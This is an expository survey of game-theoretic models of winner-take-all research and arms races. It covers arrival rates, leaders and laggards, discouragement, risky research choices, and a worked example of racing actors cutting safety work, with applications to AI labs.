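# Risk-taking in winner-take-all races with uncertain discovery times

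## How races with uncertain discovery times are modelled

A winner-take-all race is a contest in which several actors work towards the same goal and the first to reach it takes all or most of the reward. Companies race for patents, and governments have raced for weapons. In many such races, nobody knows how much work the goal will take. A firm can spend heavily for ten years and find nothing while a smaller rival succeeds in its second year. Economists were modelling research rivalry as a game in the 1960s. The classic models of patent races date from around 1980, and writers on arms races and artificial intelligence have since adapted them.

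The models describe what actors do while the outcome is still open. An actor can spend more, gamble on an unlikely line of research, skip safety work to save time, hold back, or give up. Its choice usually depends on whether it is ahead or behind, but the models differ on the direction of this effect. Most of the differences come from assumptions about the cost of staying in the race, who can cause a disaster, how reliably the better actor wins, and what rivals can see of each other.

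### Threshold prizes and arrival rates

These races offer a threshold prize, which goes to whoever first reaches a set level of progress, while coming close earns little or nothing. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, distinguishes success from victory. A firm succeeds when it perfects the device, but it wins only if it does so before any rival. A firm that succeeds a day late has done nearly the same work but earns nothing, or only an imitator's smaller payoff. Real patents leave some room for imitators, so a pure winner-take-all prize is an extreme case. In Reinganum's model, the more an imitator can earn, the more slowly every firm works.

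Uncertainty about timing enters through the arrival rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an actor makes the discovery, given that it has not yet done so. Economists also call it the hazard rate. It differs from the probability of a discovery over a longer period, because an actor can only make the discovery once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a useful conversion: a rate of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, but the event has only about an 11 percent chance of happening. (Gan's event is a catastrophe, but the arithmetic is the same for a discovery.)

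If the rate stays constant at a, the chance of a discovery by time t is 1 − exp(−at), where exp is the exponential function, and the average wait is 1/a. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. An actor with a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average, but the wait varies widely. The actor has a 39 percent chance of making the discovery within one year and a 14 percent chance of not having made it after four.

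If a second actor works independently at rate b, the chance that somebody makes the discovery in any short interval is proportional to a + b, and the first actor's part of that chance is proportional to a. This ratio is the same in every interval, so the first actor wins the race with probability a/(a+b). The expected wait for the first discovery is 1/(a+b). With rates of 0.5 and 0.25 a year, the faster actor wins two times in three, and the discovery comes after 16 months on average. Working alone, the actors would take an average of 24 and 48 months.

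*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out that this is the same game as a Tullock contest, at least for patient firms. A Tullock contest works like a lottery in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. The slower actor always holds some tickets, so it can win by luck. The extent to which luck can override performance is called the decisiveness of the race, and it becomes important in discussing close races.

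### The memoryless race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, combined these elements in a game between identical firms. Each firm pays a lump sum at the start for a constant arrival rate. A larger sum buys a higher rate, with returns that eventually diminish. The first firm to make the discovery takes the prize. When more firms enter, each invests less because its chance of winning has shrunk, but the first discovery still comes sooner because the firms' combined arrival rate is higher. Loury also found that each firm invests more than would be best for society, because its investment improves its chance of winning partly at its rivals' expense, and it has no reason to count their loss.

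Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, instead have firms pay a running cost until somebody makes the discovery. This reverses Loury's result about rivals, so each firm invests more when there are more firms in the race. A firm that succeeds today gains the prize but gives up its place in a race it might have won later anyway. Extra rivals make that place worth less, which makes success today worth more by comparison, so the firm pays for a higher rate of discovery. Whether more rivals raise or lower each firm's investment can therefore depend on a detail of the cost structure.

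Both models describe a memoryless race. With a constant arrival rate, a firm that has searched for ten years without success has the same prospects as a newcomer that works at the same rate. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this hardly counts as a race, because "no firm can ever pull ahead". The objection still applies when firms can vary their effort from moment to moment, as in Reinganum's model, because their best plans depend on the date but not on how much knowledge any firm has gathered.

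In a memoryless race, therefore, "leader" and "laggard" can only mean the faster and the slower actor, rather than the actors ahead and behind in progress, as they normally do. It also follows from Lee and Wilde's formula for expected profit that, leaving aside any entry fee, a firm expects to profit by staying in if its arrival rate times the value of the prize exceeds its running cost, regardless of its rivals' rates.

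### Races in which progress accumulates

Most research projects build on what came before, and models can represent this in several ways. Fudenberg and colleagues let a firm's arrival rate rise with its experience, which in their simplest case is the time it has spent on research. If one firm starts earlier and both keep working, the early firm has the higher arrival rate at every later date. The late starter can still win by chance, but it cannot overtake the early firm in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" only for overtaking in experience, not for winning by luck from behind.

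Other models divide the project into stages, such as a preliminary invention followed by a patentable design, each taking a random amount of time. If two actors complete stages at the same rate, and the leader needs one more stage while the laggard needs two, the laggard has a one-quarter chance of winning. It must be the next to finish a stage, which has probability one half, and then win an even race for the last stage. In these models the laggard is behind in work done, and a lucky breakthrough can close the gap.

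Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, covers both the memoryless race and the cumulative one with a single equation. A firm's arrival rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current effort, z is its stock of knowledge from past effort, λ and γ measure how much each of these helps, and ψ sets whether additional knowledge brings falling, constant or rising returns. With γ = 0 the past drops out and the race is memoryless. With γ above 0, a firm that has worked hard may make the discovery tomorrow even if it rests today. Doraszelski also lets knowledge decay, as it does when experienced staff leave. One of the cases behind the paper is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, a reaction that memoryless models cannot connect to anybody's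 accumulated progress.

### Two kinds of risk

"Taking risks" in a race can mean quite different things. One is choosing high-variance research, whose results are more spread out than those of the safe line of work, so that it can gain or lose much ground. Suppose a rival will certainly finish in two years and an actor's safe line will certainly take three. A long shot that has a one-in-five chance of finishing within a year, and otherwise never finishes, gives the actor a one-in-five chance of winning instead of none, even though it is a poor project by most standards. The constant-rate models cannot express this choice, because a single number fixes both the average wait and the spread around it. *Distributional Competition* (2026) instead lets each firm in a patent race choose a whole distribution of breakthrough times, including some chance of no breakthrough.

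Disaster risk is the chance that haste causes an accident. An actor that skips tests may reach the goal sooner but with something that fails badly. High-variance research does not endanger anyone by itself, although it can leave an actor further behind.

Disaster risk is private if only the actor who rushes suffers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) made risk private in the laboratory game they report in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A player who chose unsafe development moved 1.5 steps per round, compared with one for a safe player, but each unsafe choice raised that player's probability of a setback at the end without changing the opponent's.

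The risk is shared if a disaster hurts everyone. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Only the winning team can cause a disaster, and if it does, every team's payoff is 0, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab at any time and destroys every lab's stake, so each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger depends only on the progress of the leading firm, so a trailing firm adds nothing to it.

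Whether sharing the risk changes behaviour depends on the rest of the model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) first models private setbacks, then lets the damage spread to the other participants, and its main results do not change. The example below shows one reason this can happen.

### What equilibrium means

Each actor's best choice depends on what its rivals do, so modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each actor, in which no actor would do better by changing only its own. Reinganum uses this concept, as do Armstrong and colleagues. An equilibrium need not be good for the actors, who may all prefer another outcome that none can bring about alone.

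A race that unfolds over time needs a stricter definition of equilibrium. A laggard might threaten to continue no matter what, hoping that the leader will quit, even though carrying out the threat would only lose the laggard money if the leader stayed. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such empty threats by requiring each strategy to remain the best choice at every later point of the race, including points that the actors never expect to reach. A Markov perfect equilibrium also requires strategies to depend only on the current state of the race, such as how much progress each actor has made, and not on how the race got there. In Doraszelski's model, for example, the two firms' current stocks of knowledge determine how hard each firm works.

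### A worked example of cutting safety

The following illustrative example, which is not a result from the literature, combines the arrival rates of the memoryless race with the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues. An actor gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse an actor finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the actor does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

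The actor works at rate a and the rival at rate b. The actor can multiply its rate by m by skipping safety work, but if it then wins, a disaster follows with probability d. The rival always does its safety work. If the actor does too, the rival wins with probability q = b/(a+b).

If the actor stays safe, its expected payoff is (1 − q) + q(1 − e), or 1 − eq. If it cuts safety, the rival's chance falls to q′ = b/(ma+b), and the actor's expected payoff becomes 1 − eq′ − (1 − q′)d. Cutting safety therefore pays when

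(1 − q′)d < e(q − q′)

and putting in the values of q and q′ reduces this to

d < e · q · (1 − 1/m).

The same result can be explained without the algebra. The hasty actor owes a fraction 1 − 1/m of its victories to its extra speed. Without that speed, each of these races would have continued from the same point, and because the race is memoryless, the rival would then have won with probability q. Avoiding such a loss is worth e, so the right-hand side is the average benefit of haste per victory, and d is the harm from haste per victory.

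With m = 2, e = 1 and the earlier rates of 0.5 and 0.25 a year, the laggard's rival has a two-thirds chance of winning, so the laggard accepts a disaster probability of up to 1/3. The leader's rival has a one-third chance, so the leader accepts only up to 1/6. The laggard accepts more risk because more of the victories it gains by haste would otherwise have been defeats. Halving the enmity halves both limits, and at zero enmity neither actor accepts any risk.

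So far the rival has stayed safe. If it doubles its speed as well, q goes up, and the limits go up with it:

| Highest disaster probability accepted (m = 2, e = 1) | Rival stays safe | Rival also cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard (0.25 a year) | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| Leader (0.5 a year) | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Suppose that d is 0.2. The laggard cuts safety whatever the leader does. The leader would stay safe against a safe laggard, but its limit against a hasty one is 1/4, so it cuts safety too, and this is the only equilibrium. Because both actors now go twice as fast, the leader's chance of winning returns to two thirds and the laggard's to one third. The discovery comes after 8 months instead of 16, but the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent. The leader's expected payoff drops from 0.67 to 0.53 and the laggard's from 0.33 to 0.27.

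Whether the disaster is private or shared makes no difference in this case, because with e = 1 the loser gets 0 either way. It does matter at lower enmity. An actor with e = 0.5 would keep half the value of the race if a rival won safely, but would get nothing if the rival caused a shared disaster. The actor therefore has more reason to beat a hasty rival than a safe one, even if both are equally fast.

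Han and colleagues find the same factor in a different way. Their unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that affects only themselves. In a short race for a large prize, the group does better when everyone is safe than when everyone is unsafe if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 for s = 1.5. Yet the simulated developers, who tend to copy whoever is doing well, drift towards unsafe work whenever the probability is below about 0.78. The lower threshold exists because speed has value in itself in their model, so the whole group gains from haste when the probability of a setback is low enough. In the worked example, nobody cares how soon the race ends, and when both actors hurry, neither gains anything from the added risk.

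No actor gives up in the worked example, however far behind it is, because staying in the race doesn't reduce its payoff and even a very slow actor has some chance of coming first. Giving up could make sense only if effort reduced an actor's payoff.

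## The view that a large lead makes the laggard give up

Effort usually reduces an actor's payoff, because the actor pays for its laboratories and engineers whether or not it wins. A laggard can stop paying by leaving the race, and according to the discouragement argument, it will do so once the gap is large enough. The leader would then have nobody left to beat and could slow down, so races would be intense only while they are close.

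Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares a patent race to a running race. If running is painful, and more painful at speed, a runner who starts far behind may not bother. The leader's likely response deters the runner, since the leader could outdo any burst of speed the runner might reasonably make. The threat of that response deters the runner only if it is believable, so the models rule out empty threats.

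### How a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even a tiny lead can make the laggard give up. In their first model, two equally able firms compete for a patent worth V. Each pays c per unit of time while it works, and its arrival rate rises with experience. A beginner's arrival rate is so low that research loses money at first and becomes profitable only later. A firm working alone would profit over the whole project, but if two firms worked until the discovery, both would lose money. One firm starts earlier than the other, and a firm that stops cannot come back.

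Under these assumptions the later firm drops out immediately, however short the head start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. If both firms keep working, the early firm stays ahead and eventually has enough experience to break even over the rest of the race, even if its rival never leaves. It will not quit after that. The late firm, still short of its own break-even point, would then have to quit, and all its spending would have gone on research that cost more than it was expected to earn. Both firms can foresee this at the start, so the late firm leaves at once and the early firm has no reason to quit.

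A firm that starts one day late would have almost an even chance of winning if both firms stayed in the race, yet it still leaves. Fudenberg and colleagues write that followers "must have some hope of becoming the favorite to remain active". The size of the lead hardly matters, because the prize is too small for both firms to profit and the lead determines which one stays. If the prize were large enough for both, a small lead would not drive either firm out.

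When actors differ in more than their progress, the one that is behind may be the one whose rival gives up. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two players who take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line, with no luck involved. The players can differ in their distance from the line, their efficiency, their patience and the value they place on the prize. From most positions, one player spends nothing and the other wins at exactly the pace it would choose without a rival. From the other positions, the player who moves first jumps far enough ahead to be safe, which ends the rivalry. In an example that Vickers solves, progress grows with the square root of spending, and a player that values the prize four times as highly as an equally patient rival can win from up to twice as far from the line.

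### A staged race worked through

Luck gives the laggard a better chance if the project has several stages. In the following example, whether the laggard quits depends on the gap. Two actors compete for a prize V. Each makes discoveries at rate 1, pays c per unit of time while it works, and does not discount future payoffs. The leader needs one more discovery and never quits, while the laggard needs k.

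To win, the laggard has to make k discoveries before the leader makes one. The two actors work at the same rate, so each discovery is equally likely to come from either, and the laggard wins with probability 1/2^k.

The cost of trying depends on how long the race lasts. Together the actors make discoveries at rate 2, so the next one takes half a unit of time on average and costs the laggard c/2. Half the time the leader makes it and the race is over. Otherwise the laggard needs one discovery fewer. If W_k is the laggard's expected profit from staying when it needs k discoveries, then

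W_k = −c/2 + ½W_(k−1), with W_0 = V.

For k = 1 this gives (V − c)/2, so the laggard stays if V is greater than c. For k = 2, half of that less another c/2 comes to (V − 3c)/4, and for k = 3 the same step gives (V − 7c)/8. In general,

W_k = (V − (2^k − 1)c) / 2^k

and the laggard stays only if the prize exceeds (2^k − 1)c.

| Discoveries the laggard needs | Chance of winning | Prize must exceed | Expected profit from staying if V = 10c |
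|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | c | 4.5c |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3c | 1.75c |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7c | 0.38c |
| 4 | 1/16 | 15c | −0.31c |

With a prize of 10c, the laggard stays in the race when it needs three discoveries and quits when it needs four. The multiples of c in the third column equal the odds against the laggard, which are 1 to 1, 3 to 1, 7 to 1 and 15 to 1. Each extra discovery the laggard needs roughly doubles the prize required to keep it in the race, so doubling the prize makes up for only about one extra discovery.

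The laggard quits because its chance of winning halves with each additional discovery it needs, while its expected spending grows little. That spending rises from c/2 when it needs one discovery towards c when it needs many, because the leader will finish in about one unit of time. The laggard's past spending does not affect its decision. Assuming that the leader never quits does not change this result when V exceeds c, because an actor that needs one discovery and works at rate 1 then gains by continuing.

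### How a laggard can overtake

The laggard in this example can catch up but cannot pull ahead before the finish. It still stays in the race if the prize is big enough, because two actors that each need one more discovery can both expect a profit. Leapfrogging matters when only one actor could expect a profit from the race as a whole.

Suppose that both actors still need two discoveries and that the prize is 2.4c. Both will start, even though each would expect a small loss if both worked to the end. In that case, the race would last 1.25 units of time on average, and each would spend 1.25c for an even chance of 2.4c. They start because whoever makes the first discovery drives out the other, who would need a prize of more than 3c to continue. The survivor then expects to make 1.4c. Each actor has an even chance of being the survivor, which is worth 0.7c, and expects to spend c/2 before the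 first discovery, so each expects to gain 0.2c by competing.

Fudenberg and colleagues used a two-stage race to show how a laggard can stay in contention. One firm has a head start in the first stage, where a firm's chance of discovery at any moment rises with its experience. The follower may still make the preliminary invention and reach the second stage first, and the leader may then drop out. For some values of the costs and the prize, the follower keeps trying only for a limited time. Once the leader has enough experience, it will carry on even if the follower reaches the second stage first, so getting there first is worth less to the follower.

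A laggard can also catch up before the leader notices. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, research involves no luck, but each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm can take one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out. A firm that is one step behind sometimes takes two steps to catch up, and the leader sometimes takes two steps to guard against this.

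Suppose, for example, that the prize is 8, one step costs 0.8 and two steps cost 2, and that the leader has one step to go and the follower two. If the follower dashes while the leader goes slowly, they tie and toss a coin for the prize. In equilibrium the leader hurries half the time and the follower dashes 30 percent of the time, so the follower wins 7.5 percent of such races. On average, its winnings only just cover its costs. The leader varies its pace because the follower would dash if the leader always went slowly, and would give up if the leader always hurried, which would make the extra spending a waste.

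Halving the delay halves the gap at which the follower gives up, and with no delay even the smallest lead ends the race. In this model, better monitoring of rivals therefore makes giving up more likely. Raising the prize makes close rivals compete harder but does not bring back a firm that is two steps behind.

### Easing off instead of quitting

In the staged examples above, an actor either pays the full running cost or leaves, but real laboratories can also cut their budgets. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race with random progress in which two competitors can vary their effort. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

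Vickers computed each actor's effort in a race won by the first to complete a set number of stages. An actor's arrival rate equals its effort x, and effort costs ½x² per unit of time, so the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. The chances of winning below follow from his figures.

| Stages still needed | Leader's effort (as a share of V) | Laggard's effort (as a share of V) | Laggard's chance of winning |
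|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Leader 1, laggard 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Leader 1, laggard 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 6% |

The laggard never quits here, but it wins less often than it would if it kept pace with the leader, when its chance would be 25 percent with two stages to go and 12.5 percent with three. The leader also puts in less than half as much effort against a rival that needs three stages as against one that needs two. The actors' combined arrival rate in the last row is less than a fifth of their rate when they are level, so a wide gap slows the whole race.

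The laggard quits if staying in the race carries a large fixed cost, such as a laboratory that must be either fully staffed or closed. If a small programme is cheap to run, the laggard eases off instead and keeps one going in case it gets lucky.

The same pattern appears in other models. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage patent race in which the leader does more research than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. *To Fight or to Give Up?* replaces the finishing line with a deadline, at which the better performer wins. Effort is high while the players are tied and collapses once one of them leads. A bigger prize doesn't always raise total effort, because it also makes the players give up sooner.

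A large lead does not always make the laggard give up. In Doraszelski's model, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up. The leader's stock of knowledge gives it a reason to ease off that it would not have in a memoryless race. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 theory and found only limited support for it.

### Whether gaps tend to widen

If the leader works harder than the laggard, the gap between them tends to grow. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked when this happens between two firms that compete over a long period and earn profits along the way. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits minus the combined cost of their efforts.

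A small example shows why profits have this effect. Suppose two level firms earn 5 each, but if one pulls ahead, it earns 12 and the other earns 1. Pulling ahead is worth 7 to the leader, while preventing it is worth only 4 to the laggard, so the leader will pay more to pull ahead than the laggard will pay to stop it. If the leader earned only 8, it would gain 3 while the laggard would still lose 4, so the laggard would have more reason to fight than the leader.

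The kind of competition in the market determines which case applies. Vickers examined a series of patent races between two firms. When the firms undercut each other's prices, equally efficient firms earn almost nothing, so the firm with lower costs wins every patent and becomes steadily more dominant. When competition is milder and each invention is a modest improvement, the firm that is behind wins the next patent and takes the lead.

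In a race for a single threshold prize, nobody earns anything before the finish, so only effort costs can favour a wider or narrower gap. These costs are highest when the actors are level and fall when one is far ahead, which favours a widening gap. But Budd and colleagues also found that expectations can be self-fulfilling, because the way efforts vary with the gap affects how the gap evolves, which in turn affects the efforts. In some equilibria in numerical simulations, the laggard worked harder than the leader even though every other influence favoured the leader. Discouragement is therefore a strong tendency in these models, but being behind is not enough to cause it.

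### What a laggard learns from a rival's success

In *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, Lippman and McCardle (1987) study learning as gaining skill, though in this literature it can also mean finding out whether the goal is attainable. Spending on research gives a firm experience, which raises its chance of making the discovery, but how much it learns depends partly on luck. If the firms are identical, the leader never drops out, and the follower drops out once the lead becomes significant. If they differ in efficiency or in how much they value the invention, the leader may drop out instead.

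What competitors learn about the goal can discourage all of them. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui 1997) models firms that do not know how easy the innovation is. As time passes without success, they grow more pessimistic, invest less and may leave. Suppose an actor thinks there is an even chance that a one-stage goal can be reached at all, and that if it can, each of two rivals will reach it at rate 1. After both have failed for a time t, the actor's belief that the goal is attainable has fallen to 1/(1 + exp(2t)). It should stop when this belief times the prize V drops below c, the cost of competing per unit of time. With a prize of 10c, it stops after 1.1 units of time. Alone, it would have continued for 2.2, because it would have learned only from its own failures.

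By the same logic, a rival's success is partly good news. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) model a race with two stages, the first of which may be impossible. When one competitor completes the first stage, the other learns that it has fallen behind (the competition effect) but also that the goal is feasible (the encouragement effect).

In the staged race above, which effect is stronger depends on the prize. Suppose each actor needs two discoveries, the first of which may be impossible. If the prize is 5c, completing the first stage before the rival is worth 3c. An actor that sees only a 30 percent chance that the stage is possible will stop working, since 30 percent of 3c does not cover its cost of c. If its rival then succeeds, the actor learns that the stage is possible and resumes work despite being behind, because a prize of 5c is large enough to justify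 continuing. With a prize of 2.9c, the rival's success has the opposite effect. An actor that was confident the first stage was possible would have been working on it, but it quits when its rival finishes first, because continuing from behind would require a prize of more than 3c.

Bimpikis and colleagues conclude that if everyone knows the goal of an innovation contest is feasible, an organiser who announces one competitor's progress may discourage the others. Silence only partly helps, because competitors who hear nothing gradually come to suspect that somebody is already ahead. If feasibility is in doubt, silence can also lead them to conclude that the task is hopeless. In some cases, an organiser can do better by announcing progress after a delay. One way to announce it is to award prizes for partial progress. The Netflix Prize, for instance, offered its main prize for a 10 percent improvement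 in the company's algorithm and a first progress prize for 1 percent.

A rival's effort can also reveal how much the prize is worth. In *Fighting for Lemons*, competitors have private information about a prize that has the same value for all of them. Losing an early round suggests that the winner has favorable information about the prize, which can offset the discouragement of falling behind.

Outside organised contests, the leader itself often decides what its rivals know. In a patent race, a leader that patents an early result shows the laggard that it is behind, but also gives it technical information. Scotchmer and Green (1990), in *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law*, analyse how the law affects this trade-off. A strict novelty requirement prevents firms from patenting small advances, so less technical information passes between them. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in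 *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, the firm in Scotchmer and Green's model sometimes does not patent its first innovation.

In the staged race, a leader that could prove its success without explaining it would drive out a laggard if the prize were below 3c. If the proof reveals the discovery, the laggard needs only one more discovery and will stay for any prize above c. A leader that keeps its discovery secret keeps its technical advantage, but a laggard that does not know it is behind has no reason to give up. The leader may also publish early because it fears that someone else will patent first. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their own model to the American seed-breeding industry and estimated that the best research time for society was 43 percent longer than the time firms took.

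### Races that a state cannot afford to lose

The main objection to the discouragement argument is that some actors cannot cut their losses by quitting. A firm that abandons a patent race saves its research budget and can work on something else, whereas a state that abandons a weapons race may have to live with a rival that has the weapon. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that the United States began in the early 1980s. Its success might have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces, so the Soviet Union had a stake in the outcome apart from any benefit of having such a system itself.

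The staged race can include this stake. Suppose that a rival's victory costs the laggard L, whether or not the laggard was still competing at the time. Quitting now leads to a certain loss of L, so staying offers a chance to avoid that loss as well as to win the prize. The laggard stays if

V + L > (2^k − 1)c

where V + L is the whole difference between winning and losing. With V = 10c and L = 10c, it continues when it needs four discoveries, whereas without the threat it would quit at that point. It still quits when it needs five. To keep going when it needs ten, it would have to value the difference between victory and defeat at more than 1,023c.

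A state whose security is threatened gives up later, but each additional stage still roughly doubles the stake needed to keep it in the race. How much this doubling matters depends on the size of the stake relative to the running cost, c. A firm whose prize is worth ten times c will leave fairly soon. A government that believes its survival is at risk may value victory at thousands of times c, so it might not give up at any gap that is likely to arise.

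A defensive motive can even strengthen an actor's position. Vickers describes a further model, developed with Harris, in which one player gains a strategic advantage because it wants only to prevent its rival from winning. Vickers had in mind a monopolist keeping a competitor out of its market, but a state that fears a rival's weapon more than it wants its own is in a similar position.

Even among states, falling behind can weaken effort without ending it. Using an earlier model in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, Koubi (1998) found that countries tend to spend most on developing a weapon when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, and both tend to spend more when the laggard catches up. Harris and Vickers found something similar for competitors that can vary their effort, so replacing firms with states does not by itself overturn the discouragement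 argument.

A second limitation, for both firms and states, is that laggards in these models can work harder, ease off or leave, but cannot change the kind of research they do. A laggard too far behind to win by ordinary work might gamble on high-variance research before giving up.

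## The view that the laggard gambles before it gives up

In models that let a laggard switch to high-variance research, the laggard may still drop out if the gap is wide enough, but it gambles first at narrower gaps.

### Why a threshold favours spread

An actor competing for a threshold prize should care about its chance of reaching the threshold rather than its average progress. Suppose a safe line of research always gains 8 points, while a risky line gains 14 points with probability 0.2 and 4 points otherwise. The risky line is worse on average, since 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6. An actor that needs 10 points should still choose it, because it has a 20 percent chance of success and the safe line has none. An actor that needs 7 points should choose the safe line, because it is certain to succeed and the risky line has an 80 percent chance of failing.

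Whether an actor has a reason to gamble depends on whether safe work is likely to be enough to win. The laggard is more often in the position of the actor that needs 10, because it usually has to get past wherever the leader will be. But a laggard that works faster than the leader may be able to overtake it by safe work alone, and a leader that expects a faster rival to pass it has a reason to gamble.

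The same reasoning applies when the race has a long way to go. An actor's chance of winning is close to zero when it is far behind and close to one when it is far ahead, and it rises steeply in between. Suppose that a laggard has a 2 percent chance of winning, which would rise to 10 percent if it gained a step and fall to zero if it lost one. A coin toss between gaining and losing a step would give it a 5 percent chance on average, more than double its current chance, even though its expected progress is unchanged. The leader has a 98 percent chance, which would rise to 100 percent if it gained a step and fall to 90 percent if it lost one, so the same coin toss would cut its chance to 95 percent on average. The curve relating an actor's position to its chance of winning is convex where the laggard is and concave where the leader is.

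### Races in which actors choose only the spread

*A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) isolates this effect in a game with a deadline. One player wants the gap between them to be positive at the deadline, and the other wants it to be negative. Both can change how much the gap fluctuates, but not the average direction in which it moves.

Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, removed the deadline. At every moment, each player in their game receives a payoff that rises with its lead but stays within fixed bounds, as a firm's market share stays between zero and 100 percent. They showed that there is a Markov perfect equilibrium in which patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead, because the upper bound leaves them little to gain, and gamble when they are far enough behind, because the lower bound leaves them little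 to lose. Patience matters because an impatient player cares mostly about payoffs near its present position, where the payoff curve may bend either way.

Under a further condition, Cabral and Anderson found that both players gamble while neither is far ahead. The gap between them then changes quickly, and one player soon dominates. Two equal rivals may therefore both choose high-variance research even though it is no better on average than safe research.

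*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds a similar tendency in a two-stage race in which firms also decide how much to invest. The leader invests more, and the laggard is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average.

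A leader with several rivals may need a bigger lead before it can play safe. In a model of tournaments between fund managers, Chen and colleagues found that trailing funds take as much risk as they can. A leader that is well ahead cuts its risk sharply, but one with only a small lead takes the same risk as the others. A small lead may not be enough partly because any one of the rivals could pass the leader. If ten laggards each have an independent 20 percent chance of passing a leader that plays safe, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will.

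### Choosing a different path from the leader

A laggard can also create spread by doing something different from the leader, even if no available project is especially risky. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, modelled two players that spend the same fixed amount on research and choose only which of two paths to follow. If they choose the same path, either both advance a step or neither does, while their results are independent if they choose different paths. In Cabral's example, two laboratories working on superconductors must each pick a type of ceramic, and whether a ceramic works doesn't depend on which laboratory tries it.

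Suppose path A succeeds half the time and path B 40 percent of the time. A laggard that follows the leader down path A can never close the gap. If it takes path B instead, it gains a step on the leader with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, and loses a step with probability 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. The gap grows by an average of a tenth of a step per round, but the laggard has some chance of catching up.

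The leader wants to copy the laggard, since it stays ahead as long as both succeed or fail together. Each player therefore has a reason to be unpredictable. When the two paths are equally good and the leader is far enough ahead, each player chooses between them at random with equal probability. When one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half the time. The gap then tends to widen, even though both players spend the same amount, because the laggard gives up some average progress to differ from the leader. In the previous section's models, gaps widened because the leader worked harder.

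Cabral notes that the result has limits. If one path is much better than the other, both players take it. The argument also assumes only two players, who choose at the same time. In competitive sailing, the leader of a two-boat race copies its rival's moves, but a leader with many rivals cannot copy them all, and its best strategy is much less clear.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) examines whether competition makes research projects too risky or too similar. In Cabral's model, the leader pushes towards similar projects and the laggard towards different ones. Society may gain from the laggard's choice. In the numerical example, at least one player succeeds 70 percent of the time if they take different paths, but only 50 percent if both take path A.

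### Gambling with the option to quit

Players cannot leave the race in these models, so the models don't show whether a laggard would rather gamble or quit. Liu (2023) combines the two choices in *Hail Mary Pass*. The title comes from American football, where a losing team may throw a very long pass in the last seconds, with little chance of success.

Two equally able actors compete for a prize P. Each pays c per unit of time while it stays in the race, discounts future payoffs at rate r, and cannot return after quitting. Each can see the other's progress. An actor's progress k changes according to

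dk = (1 + aπ) dt + aσ dw

where a is 0 if the actor does safe research and 1 if it gambles. Safe research advances at a steady speed of 1. The risky line advances at an average speed of 1 + π, and the term σ dw adds random movement up and down. After one unit of time on the risky line, the actor has moved 1 + π on average, with a standard deviation of σ.

Only the leader can make the discovery, and it does so at a constant rate λ. Progress therefore matters only because it decides who leads. A bigger lead makes the leader harder to overtake but does not speed up the discovery. The ratio φ = λP/c measures how profitable the race is. If φ is below 1, even an actor with no rival would lose money.

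The equilibrium depends on how the average speed of the risky line compares with that of the safe one.

| Average speed of the risky line | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| The same or slower | Gambles, then quits when the gap reaches k* | Plays safe |
| Somewhat faster | Gambles, then quits when the gap reaches k* | Plays safe with a small lead, gambles when the laggard is close to quitting |
| Much faster | Gambles, then quits when the gap reaches k* | Always gambles |

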